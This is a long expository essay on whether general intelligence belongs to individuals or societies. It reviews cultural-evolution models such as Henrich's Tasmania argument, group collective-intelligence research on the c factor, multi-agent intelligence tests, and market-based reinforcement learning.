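Boyd and colleagues explain why being able to copy doesn't automatically benefit a species. Suppose that a good hunting method brings in 10 units of food and that working one out uses up 3, so independent learners end up with 7 each. The first imitator copies a learner and keeps all 10, so imitation spreads. But the ice and the game change from year to year, and once imitators copy other imitators, much of what they copy is out of date. Their average return falls until it reaches 7, when imitation no longer has an advantage and stops spreading. Learners and imitators then both average 7, the same as everyone got before anyone copied.

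Copying helps a population only if it improves what there is to copy. This can happen if people experiment when a problem is easy and copy when it is hard. They can also start with a reasonably good bow and make small changes to it, which is much easier than designing one from nothing. If they copy whoever is most successful, good methods spread even when nobody knows why they work. An Inuit man who copied the shape of one expert's bow and the way another attached the sinew might have a better bow than either expert without inventing anything.

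### Can a small population lose its skills?

Henrich (2004) built a mathematical model of copying the best in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Copies also vary through luck, mistakes and experiments, and β measures how much they vary.

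With the probability curve that Henrich uses, the best of N people exceeds the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that person and on average ends up α − 0.577β below them. (The 0.577 appears because the curve has a long upper tail, so a few lucky copies pull the average above the typical copy.) The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore

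Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For example, take β = 1, a simple skill with α = 5 and a complex skill with α = 8:

| | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners | Learners needed to avoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple skill | +3.87 | +2.26 | about 83 |
| Complex skill | +0.87 | −0.74 | about 1,670 |

If the pool shrinks from 4,000 to 800, people keep getting better at the simple skill but steadily worse at the complex one, even though no individual has become less intelligent.

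Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians. Leaving out children, older people and the other sex, Henrich estimates that any one craft had about 800 potential learners. Their toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Archaeologists have also found signs of decline on the island. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

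Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder climate and hunted similar animals, yet used bows, nets, barbed spears and good canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

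Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticise both the model and the evidence. They point out that children in small-scale societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best expert. In simulations where everyone copies a parent or the most common behaviour, population size does not affect skill. Henrich had partly anticipated this. If a fraction p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, his formula is multiplied by p, so change is slower but the threshold stays the same. The threshold disappears only when p is zero. The effect of population size therefore depends on whether people ever look beyond their parents, and whether they choose skilled people to copy when they do. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, argue that people do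 both. They say that foragers learn first from their parents and then from others who do better, as when the Aka of central Africa learn from great hunters. They also claim that the studies Vaesen and colleagues cite for parental learning support this two-stage pattern.

The objection about bone points is more damaging. The model implies that the hardest skills should disappear first. Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are definitely known to have stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Henrich and colleagues do not discuss bone points in their short reply. Henrich's case is stronger if the Tasmanians also lost warm clothing, which they may have made with bone points, but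 the evidence for that loss is less direct.

Comparisons between many societies are mixed too. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology, and only two supported an effect of size. Collard, the second author of this critique, had reported such an effect in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative results use census figures, whereas the theory is about the number of people who share information. This is a fair point, but it makes negative results easy to explain away unless researchers measure that number independently. The definition of complexity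 also matters. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that population size has a much smaller role in the models if complexity means how much a technology's parts depend on each other, rather than how hard it is to copy.

The dispute does not seem to have changed how researchers on Henrich's side present the case. Derex (2026) still presents Tasmania as a well-known example of cultural loss in the encyclopedia article *Cumulative Culture*, though he is not neutral, since he also signed the 2016 reply.

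Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the model gives little support to the claim that groups are themselves intelligent. The size of the learning pool is a property of the population, but the population in the model doesn't choose anything. It improves because its members copy its best member.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers control how many people learn from each other. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Derex and others, *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, as a laboratory demonstration of the loss they infer for Tasmania. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews such experiments and reports that improvements accumulate more readily in larger groups and in partially connected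 ones. Partial connection may help because people who all watch the same expert tend to end up with the same solution, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine. These experiments are stronger evidence for the causal claim than the archaeology is, at least for simple tasks over short periods.

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, asked whether people need to understand what they are improving. Participants in a chain took turns moving four weights along a wheel's spokes to make it travel faster down a sloping rail, each building on the previous person's work. According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, two physical factors matter: weights close to the axle let the wheel roll faster, and a higher centre of mass gives it a quicker start. These conflict because the centre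 of mass can sit above the axle only if the top weight is further out than the bottom one.

To measure understanding, Derex and colleagues asked participants to predict which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axle, and five in the centre of mass. As the researchers had predicted, the wheels got faster from one generation to the next while understanding stayed flat. When participants also passed on their theories, progress was no quicker. Derex and colleagues report that most of the theories concerned only one salient factor, and that inheriting a wrong theory narrowed the range of wheels the next person tried.

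Boyd and colleagues describe a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Pregnant and breastfeeding women in some Fijian villages avoid fish that often carry toxins. The women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them, and they learn the taboos from respected women without much discussion of why they work.

However, people can think about how to improve something even without a correct theory of it. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History pointed out that participants avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse on both factors, so they were not moving the weights at random. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* mentions a conflicting result from another experiment with the same framework,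 in which understanding did speed up improvement. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that the participants in this research had all learned some physics at school, which makes them a poor model of prehistoric toolmakers. In a basket-making experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who worked alone also improved their designs from one attempt to the next.

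Understanding should matter more when circumstances change. Someone who has copied a recipe for glue can repeat it as long as the same tree grows nearby, but if the tree dies out, she needs to know what its sap did in the glue. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* similarly argues that adapting a technique to a new situation often requires knowing why it worked. That makes understanding especially important for *general* intelligence. The wheel experiment shows that a chain of people can solve a problem that none of them understands, but the problem stayed the same throughout.

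The chain is a little like Ludwig's walkers and their paths. The last wheel is better than the first, and no participant could take credit for all of the improvement. But each participant chose only their own settings. The experiment supports the causal claim, and nothing in it requires the chain itself to be an agent.

### How little people know about zips

People do not usually notice how much they rely on others' knowledge. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. When they rated themselves again after writing step-by-step explanations of four of the items, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as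 national capitals. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and later researchers have found it in children and in experts.

One explanation is that people count what they could easily look up as already known. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from April 2026, suggests that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests instead that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work. If so, the illusion is partly a misunderstanding of the question, since someone who can zip up a coat does understand zips in one sense.

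Either way, the finding supports the causal claim and the premise that individuals know rather little on their own. People can use zips because somebody else knows how to make them. The experiment doesn't show that a society as a whole understands zips, since a single engineer might have the missing knowledge.

### A ship's navigation team

The best evidence for a stronger claim comes from a study of ship navigation. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how sailors on a US Navy ship found their position near land. Two sailors, on opposite sides of the ship, sighted landmarks and reported the direction of each by telephone. A third told them when to take the sightings and wrote the directions down. A fourth drew the directions as lines on a chart, and the point where the lines crossed was the ship's position. The team repeated this every few minutes,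 and no one sailor did the whole computation.

One trained sailor can do all these jobs when the ship is far from land and there is plenty of time. So one person can understand the whole problem, but near the coast one person can't finish the work before the answer is out of date.

Hutchins also saw the team lose its gyrocompass, the instrument that gave true directions, while the ship was entering harbour. The sailors now had to work out each direction by adding four numbers. If the magnetic compass showed a heading of 50°, the corrections for the ship's magnetism and the earth's were 2° and 14°, and a lighthouse lay 100° to the right of the bow, the lighthouse's true direction was 50 + 2 + 14 + 100 = 166°. The first three numbers are the same for every landmark sighted at that moment, so a team that adds them once, to get 66°, needs five additions for three landmarks instead of nine. But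 someone has to do this part of the sum and pass it on at the right time. The sailors tried various arrangements under pressure and settled into a stable division of labour. In Hutchins's account, the division arose from small adjustments to each other's work, and nobody had planned it as a whole.

This supports more than the causal claim, because a navigator alone on the bridge would lose the ability to fix the ship's position at that pace. The position on the chart is an output of the team, and it is natural to credit the team with finding it, although someone who favours the manifestation claim can say that each sailor has abilities he can exercise only in the team. The group claim seems right here in Legg and Hutter's sense of intelligence. It is less clear that the team has a mind. Rupert's objection to group minds applies here too, and the unplanned division of labour doesn't refute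 it, since people can adjust to one another without another mind overseeing them.

The team is also an easy case for group intelligence, because finding a ship's position is one narrow task and everyone on board wants to avoid the rocks. That shared goal makes the group a team in Lee and colleagues' sense, rather than a society.

### Gifted individuals

People from the same society differ greatly and persistently in ability, which may seem odd if most ability comes from society. Ian Deary and colleagues, in *The Stability of Individual Differences in Mental Ability from Childhood to Old Age* (2000), gave 101 Scots aged 77 the same intelligence test they had taken at school in 1932, when they were 11. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.63, so the differences between these people had persisted through 66 years of different jobs, marriages and illnesses.

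This is good evidence that individuals have lasting abilities of their own, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that only societies are intelligent. But it concerns differences between people, not how much any of them could do without the others. Pupils who learn long division from the same teacher will get different marks for reasons that have little to do with her, even though none of them could do it without being taught. Franklin's crew presumably included some very clever men, and they starved with the rest. Herrmann and colleagues also found no significant difference between children and apes in how much individuals varied, so such variation does not explain why humans can do so much more.

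Discoveries that began with one person are a more direct challenge. Boyd and colleagues describe the case of Jens Reimer, a respected Inuit hunter in West Greenland. Hunters there could not fire guns from their kayaks, because a kayak veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 Reimer began trying to steady his kayak. He trailed a line behind it, which didn't work, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, but their rudders were so poorly made that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The rudders turned out to keep the kayak steady in that position. Others went on improving the design for about fifty years.

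Without Reimer the keel might have come much later, so he deserves more credit than he would get in a theory about anonymous crowds. But he borrowed the idea from European ships, and it worked only after other people had copied it badly. Henrich's model also depends on people like Reimer, because all progress in it comes from whoever happens to do best in each generation. A larger population helps mainly because it is more likely to contain such a person. But their success in the model is mostly luck, and the model would have to change if the same few people kept making the discoveries because they reasoned better.

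Recent work gives individual reasoning a larger role. Derex now calls it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it. He cites *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2025), in which Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture is distinctive because it keeps producing new kinds of things, not just better versions of old ones. Derex suggests that this may require people to invent new goals, combine ideas and see analogies. Reimer did something like this when a ship's rudder made him think of his kayak. He would not have got the idea by blindly copying the best hunter.

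## Can the general intelligence of a group be measured?

A ship's navigation team is good at one job. To find out whether some groups are good at many jobs, psychologists have adapted the method Spearman used to study individuals. They give many groups the same varied tasks and check whether the groups that do well at one also do well at the others.

The best-known attempt is by Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. Each group solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made a joint moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and did a typing task. Each member also took an intelligence test alone. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer, so the researchers could test whether the earlier scores predicted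 success at a new task.

### From five tasks to one number

The first step is to compute how scores on each pair of tasks correlate across the 40 groups. All ten correlations among the five tasks were positive. The average was 0.28, and the highest was 0.50, between the puzzles and typing.

The next step is to put the scores on a common scale, so that each task has a variance of 1 and the five together have a total of 5. A computer then searches for the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from group to group. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance.) If the tasks correlate, this sum varies more than any single task does, because a group that is high on one tends to be high on the rest. If every correlation were exactly r, the best weights would all be equal, and the variance of the sum would be

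1 + 4r

If scores on the five tasks all correlated at r = 0.28, the first factor would explain 2.12 of the total variance of 5, or 42 per cent. The actual correlations were unequal, and with the best weights the first factor explained 43 per cent. The next factor explained only 18 per cent. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence.

The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. With r = 0, the formula gives 1, so even five unrelated tasks would yield a first factor that explains 20 per cent of the variance. In a small sample, chance correlations push this figure up. Woolley and colleagues therefore counted a factor as more than chance only if it exceeded 1.38, or about 28 per cent, and *c* was well above that. But the 43 per cent also includes variance specific to single tasks, such as luck. With a method that excludes this variance, *c* accounted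 for 31 per cent.

The tasks differ widely around that average. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists each task's loading, which is the strength of its link to *c*. Squaring the loading gives the share of the task's variance that *c* explains.

| Task | Loading on *c* | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.73 | 53% |
| Typing | 0.69 | 48% |
| Shopping trip | 0.57 | 32% |
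| Moral reasoning | 0.36 | 13% |
| Brainstorming | 0.32 | 10% |

A group's *c* is therefore a fair guide to how well it solves puzzles but a poor one to how well it brainstorms. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) made this a central objection. It re-examined six published samples, found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks, and concluded that there was not enough evidence for collective intelligence of this kind. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence.

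Tests of individual intelligence can also have low loadings. Rowe and colleagues report that when 85 people took a four-part test, the general factor explained an average of 30 per cent of the variance in each part. Rejecting *c* because its loadings are low would therefore mean rejecting a good many tests of individuals too.

### Clever members or good teamwork?

As with *g*, the factor alone does not explain why the scores are correlated. Some groups may do better across tasks because their members are cleverer, try harder, or work together better.

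Woolley and colleagues looked for the explanation by checking what else correlated with *c*. They combined their first experiment with a second, in which 152 groups of two to five people did a broader set of tasks. The first factor in the second experiment explained 44 per cent of the variance.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Members' average IQ | 0.15 |
| Highest IQ in the group | 0.19 |
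| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Inequality in how often members spoke | −0.41 |

The figure for speaking comes from a subset of groups whose members wore badges that recorded their conversations. Groups scored lower when a few people did most of the talking. The women in the sample scored higher than the men on social sensitivity, which largely explained why groups with more women did better. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

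These correlations leave the causes uncertain. Taking equal turns might help a group use what everyone knows, but people might also share the conversation more evenly when the work is going well. The researchers did not control how much anyone spoke, so they could not separate these two explanations. There is also a problem with the test of social sensitivity, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research suggesting that many ordinary adults score near the top, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

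*c* also predicted success at the final task better than members' average IQ did. In the first experiment, where the task was checkers, *c* correlated with success at 0.52 and average IQ at 0.18. In the second, where groups had half an hour to plan and build a house, garage and pool with limited materials and strict building codes, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.18.

IQ predicts group performance weakly partly because random groups differ less in average IQ than individuals differ in IQ. High and low scores cancel out, so the averages for groups of three spread only 58 per cent as widely as individual scores. When 63 people did the building task alone, IQ correlated with performance at 0.33. If an extra point of average IQ helped a group as much as an extra point helps a person working alone, and everything else varied as much among groups as among individuals, the correlation would still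 fall to about 0.20, close to the 0.18 that Woolley and colleagues found. A manager who filled a whole team with high scorers might therefore gain more than the group correlations suggest.

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, gave IQ a far larger role. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Groups with more women or more equal turn-taking did no better. When they combined their second and third studies in one model, social sensitivity had no influence on the general factor. They disputed the cause of the correlation between a group's scores, not its existence. According to Rowe and colleagues, the first factor explained 40 per cent of the variance in one of their studies and 50 per cent in another. If Bates and Gupta are right, as *High-performing teams* points out, *c* is only a special case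 of individual intelligence.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta used several tasks that resemble ordinary IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters, and these correlated very strongly with each other. A group can solve such a puzzle as soon as one member sees the answer and the others accept it, so it is close to a disjunctive task in Steiner's sense, and individual members' ability should matter a great deal. Typing a text together needs more coordination. By contrast, Barlow and Dennis tested 86 online groups on brainstorming, a shopping trip and a choice between college applicants, and found no general factor. Rowe and colleagues suggest that such tasks are poor test items, since nobody has shown that they measure intelligence reliably. But if researchers keep only the items that behave like IQ tests, they make it more likely that *c*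 will turn out to be IQ.

Differences in effort could also create a general factor, even among equally able groups, because a bored group will do badly at everything. Crede and Howardson saw signs of low effort in the data and thought it might have inflated the correlations. They raised a similar concern about the data being nested, meaning that scores come in clusters, as when the same few people do every task together. Woolley and colleagues replied that the data did not support the idea that members' effort and abilities had inflated the correlations.

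### Has anyone else found *c*?

Rowe and colleagues reviewed 14 studies covering 19 samples and 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced *c* in every attempt, but independent researchers partly or completely failed in all of theirs. The difference could have an innocent explanation, since the two sets of researchers often used different tasks and about 80 per cent of the studies had too few groups to detect the main correlations reliably. The review is also not entirely neutral, because Rowe ran one of the independent studies. Still, it is a good reason not to treat *c* as an established fact.

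The review's pooled figures are awkward for both sides. Across eight samples, *c* correlated with performance on later tasks at 0.26, half the correlation Woolley and colleagues found with checkers. All but one of those samples came from researchers associated with Woolley. But members' average IQ correlated with later performance at only 0.06 across five samples, which is surprisingly low if IQ explains most of what groups achieve. In three earlier meta-analyses, which did not involve *c*, the correlation between average IQ and group performance was 0.28.

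*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, *c*, which predicted performance on tasks outside the set used to compute it. How members collaborated was the best predictor of *c*, followed by individual skill and the make-up of the group. The study largely answers the complaint about small samples. It does less to address the lack of independent replication, because Woolley and Malone worked on both this paper and the 2010 one.

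Some of the same researchers have since proposed a more complicated structure. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, found that a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than other plausible models, especially in groups that had worked together for some time. They report the same numbers of studies, people and groups as Riedl and colleagues, so this appears to be a new analysis of the same data rather than another replication.

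Few would now dispute that groups' scores on different tasks tend to correlate. Rowe and colleagues counted 171 correlations across 12 samples, and 95 per cent were positive. It remains unclear how far this extends beyond puzzle-like tasks and how much of it is due to the members' own abilities. Later work can omit this dispute. For example, *Socially-Minded Intelligence* reports in its review of earlier research that the collective intelligence factor, *c*, accounts for 43 per cent of performance on a variety of group tasks, but does not mention the critics.

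Even if everyone accepted *c*, it would not follow that general intelligence belongs to groups. *c* compares groups with other groups, just as *g* compares individuals with other individuals, so a group could have the highest *c* in the sample and still do worse than its best member would alone. Woolley and colleagues call *c* a property of the group itself. If turn-taking does improve performance, then part of the explanation lies in something no member has alone, though this also fits the manifestation claim. The groups in the original experiments were also temporary teams working on a shared task, so they are poor stand-ins for a society.

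### Adding other agents to a test

To compare a group with an individual, a tester needs one scale for both. Universal intelligence provides one in principle, and computer scientists have built practical tests from it. On an early prototype, humans usually scored about the same as fairly simple programs. One possible reason is that the prototype contained almost no other agents, so people had no chance to show their social abilities.

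*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* describes an experiment in which researchers put several agents into an intelligence test together. The environment is a network of nine cells. Two special agents, Good and Evil, move around it in a repeating pattern, avoiding cells that other agents occupy. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, and each reward halves in value at every step until an agent collects it. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent moving at random averages 0 when alone.

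The researchers used six agents. An *oracle* could foresee Good's next move. A *follower* went to Good's cell whenever Good was next to it and otherwise moved at random, trying to avoid Evil. A third agent always moved at random. The other three were standard learning programs called Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, which record how well each action has worked in each situation. In the competitive version of the test, agents that landed on the same cell split the reward.

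| Agents in the environment | Steps | Average reward of the learners |
|---|---|---|
| One learner alone | 10,000 | Approaching the follower's, which is just above 0.5 |
| All six, competing | 10,000 | About the same as the random agent's |
| Three learners and the random agent, competing | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners only, competing | 100,000 | Near 0.2 for two of them, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

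The learners failed mainly because their tables were too large. A learner alone with Good and Evil faces roughly 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 arrangements of the three, ignoring the rewards. Five more agents raise this to 729 × 9⁵, or about 43 million. The learners treat each arrangement as a separate situation, so in 10,000 steps they can hardly ever meet the same one twice. Losing rewards to the oracle was not the main problem, since the follower, which is not very clever, still did well against the oracle, and the learners did badly even after the researchers removed both.

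In the cooperative version, all the agents pool their rewards and each receives the average, so the tester can score the group as a unit. With the random agent present, the learners did even worse than when they competed, because the average can fall even when a learner makes a good move, if another agent makes a bad one. Without the random agent, they did slightly better than in competition, and SARSA gained the most. One explanation is that cooperating agents benefit from spreading out, since two that land on the same cell collect only one reward between them.

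The researchers also set a team of two Q-learning agents against a team of two SARSA agents. The two teams did about equally well, but there was a large gap within each team. One member usually earned around 0.13 and the other almost nothing, so the team average was about 0.065, the same as if both had earned that amount. Even an accurate group score may therefore not show whether the members work together or one of them does nearly everything.

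Adding agents also changes what makes a test hard. The researchers estimated the complexity of each environment by compressing a description of its layout and of the paths that Good and Evil followed. The learners did worse in more complex environments and quite well in the simplest ones, even with other agents present. But the other agents made the task harder in a way the estimate did not capture. An environment can be simple to describe and still be hard, even if the description includes the other agents. For example, a chess program that searches every possible line of play can be short, which makes it a simple opponent in Legg and Hutter's sense, but nobody could beat it given enough computing time.

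### Who should the opponents be?

In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) define social intelligence as expected performance in a set of environments that contain other agents. They accept that a score depends on how able those agents are, and they treat social intelligence as a relative property. A score is therefore meaningful only if the tester specifies the environments, the other agents and who is on whose team. They distinguish *competitive* social intelligence, where the other agents compete for the same rewards, from *cooperative* social intelligence, where the other agents share them. Under this definition, being friendly or generous counts only if it improves performance.

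Changing the other agents can reverse the ranking of two agents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats a population that always chooses scissors, while a player who always chooses paper loses to it. If the population always chooses rock, the paper player wins every game and the rock player only draws, so neither player is better in general.

This makes it difficult to design a test. To know how hard it is, the tester must know how intelligent the other agents are, and finding that out requires a test. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and others proposed a way out of the circle, called the *Darwin–Wallace distribution* after the two discoverers of natural selection. It starts with very simple agents and lets performance determine which of them remain:

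1. Draw an environment and a set of agents at random, using the same weighting by simplicity as in universal intelligence for both. Most of the first agents are therefore extremely simple.
2. Let the agents interact for a number of steps and collect rewards.
3. Remove some of the agents, with a probability that depends on their past rewards, and replace them with new ones drawn from the previous generation's distribution. Sometimes replace the environment too.
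4. Use the resulting mix of agents as the population for the next generation, and repeat.

Suppose 10 per cent of the first agents are followers and 90 per cent move at random. In each generation, half of the random agents die and all the followers survive. The deaths leave 45 per cent of the places empty. A tenth of the replacements are followers, so their share rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. It reaches about 21 per cent in the next generation and 29 per cent in the one after. Anyone who takes the test later faces more agents skilled at chasing Good. A score can then refer to a generation, much as a chess player's record means more if we know the league.

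Running the whole process looks impractical because the first generations would consist mostly of programs that do nothing interesting. The researchers who tested the six agents suggest approximating it with existing AI programs whose ability they have already measured. They also think the process might need fewer generations than people feared, since adding just a few dull agents made the learners' scores collapse. But the scores collapsed mainly because the learners stored every situation separately. A learner that could recognise similar situations might be hardly affected by a few random movers, and the researchers guess that humans would cope. So the experiment is weak evidence that early generations would test social intelligence in anything but very simple learners.

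Selection also does not guarantee that each generation is more able than the last. If most agents in one generation always play rock, paper players will do best and become common, and then scissors players will do best. The population could repeat this cycle forever without later generations becoming any harder to beat than the first.

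## Is a single mind already made of many agents?

Some researchers reject the contrast between individuals and societies because they think an individual mind is already a kind of society. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as a large collection of simple, mindless processes, which he called agents. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder builds the tower by switching on simpler agents that find a block, grasp it or put it down. Builder seems to know how to build towers, but it consists only of parts that switch other parts on and off. Another agent, Wrecker, works to knock the tower over, and the child's behaviour depends on which agent prevails.

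Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, extend this idea to everything intelligent. They argue that intelligent behaviour comes from interactions among parts at every level, including ant colonies, bodies, brains, small groups and cultures. In their view, a group looks like an individual when its parts depend on each other very heavily, and the human brain is an extreme case. The difference between a group and an individual can be gradual. Slime moulds, for example, can live and reproduce as single cells, but unrelated cells can also gather into something like a body, in which many of them stop reproducing. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, similarly call a multicellular organism a society of cells.

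A mind made of many agents can still be intelligent as an individual, just as a clock keeps time through the interaction of its gears. But knowing that a mind has many parts doesn't help us decide whether general intelligence belongs to individuals or to societies. If a surgeon is a collective of cells and a hospital is a collective of staff, we still have to work out which collective can transplant a heart.

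A more specific version of the view is that agents with separate objectives can together form one agent with a single objective. Computer scientists have built systems in which this happens.

### Buying the right to act

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum developed the *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. As Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *Economy of Minds*, Hayek argued that market prices let people coordinate using knowledge that no central authority could collect. Baum applied this to a computer program made of simple rules. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later version of his machine, in which each agent has a rule, one possible action, some money and a bid:

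1. The agents hold an auction, and the highest bidder becomes the owner of the world.
2. The new owner pays its bid to the previous owner and may then perform its action.
3. The agents hold another auction, and so on until the task ends.
4. Agents with more than 1,000 units of money may create children, and all agents pay a small tax on the computing time they use.

Earlier versions charged a fixed tax and removed any agent that ran out of money.

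The payments are a way to work out which of many steps deserves credit for a success, which is a basic difficulty in learning. An agent that sets up a later success may earn no reward directly, but it can sell the improved situation to the next agent to act. If it makes the situation worse, later agents bid less and it loses money.

The idea of agents bidding to act goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Baum's contribution was to enforce property rights strictly. But when Chang, Kaushik and colleagues wrote *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they knew of no proof that these earlier bidding schemes would produce the best behaviour for the whole system. They set out to design a market for which they could prove something similar.

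### One payment in a two-step task

In Chang and colleagues' "societal decision-making", each agent can make one particular change to the world and learns how much to bid for the chance to make it. The agents bid in a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This encourages honest bidding, since the winner's bid doesn't affect the price.

Suppose a robot can either take a coin worth 5 from the floor, which ends the task, or open a cupboard, which earns nothing in itself. If it opens the cupboard, it can then take either a gold ring worth 10 or a silver ring worth 4. Each action has two identical agents. Each agent bids what its action is worth to the whole system, which is the immediate reward plus the most the system can earn afterwards.

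| Move | Action | Immediate reward | Each agent's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Take the coin | 5 | 5 |
| First | Open the cupboard | 0 | 10 |
| Second | Take the gold ring | 10 | 10 |
| Second | Take the silver ring | 4 | 4 |

The two openers tie at 10. One wins, pays the second-highest bid, which is also 10, and opens the cupboard. The two gold agents then bid 10 each, and the winner pays 10 to the opener and collects the ring. The opener's profit is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 and the gold agent's is 10 − 10 = 0, because each winner has to compete with an exact copy of itself.

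The bids form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own bid. A coin agent that bid 11 would win, but it would pay 10 for a coin worth 5. An opener that bid 9 would lose to its twin and still earn 0. The robot ends up with the gold ring, just as a single agent with the best policy would, although each agent tried only to maximise its own profit.

The copies prevent two problems by making the two highest bids equal. With only one gold agent and one silver agent, the gold agent would pay 4 even if it bid 100. In the basic version of the market, the opener receives the highest bid, so opening the cupboard would seem to be worth 100. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. If the opener instead received only the 4 that the gold agent paid, it would bid 4 in the first auction and lose to the coin agent, and the robot would get 5 instead of 10.

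Chang and colleagues proved that honest bidding is an equilibrium of such a market, but it may not be the only one. In their example, one agent values winning at 1 but bids 100, and another values it at 2 but bids 0. The first agent wins even though it values winning less, and the second would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither has a reason to change its bid. In practice, the agents must also learn what to bid. In a simulated chain of states where only the last step earned a reward, the best version with copies learned the best policy, but the versions without copies did not.

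Dividing a mind up like this may also have advantages. Chang and colleagues trained a market to reach a green goal by choosing among ready-made skills, then moved the reward to a blue goal. The market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills, and fewer of its internal weights changed. They suggest that local payments let the parts learn more independently, though they say their analysis is not comprehensive.

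Legg and Hutter's measure would give the market the same score as a single agent with the same policy, because it depends only on behaviour. A system can therefore be one agent and many agents at once. But the agents' interests combine into a single goal because the researchers designed the payment rules and chose one reward for the whole task, and not every collection of self-interested agents has such rules.

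### Conversations inside a reasoning model

*Reasoning models* are a less obvious case. These language models are trained to write out their reasoning, known as a trace, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these traces work partly by simulating a discussion between different perspectives. The paper notes that theorists such as George Herbert Mead and Mikhail Bakhtin also described human thought as an internalised conversation.

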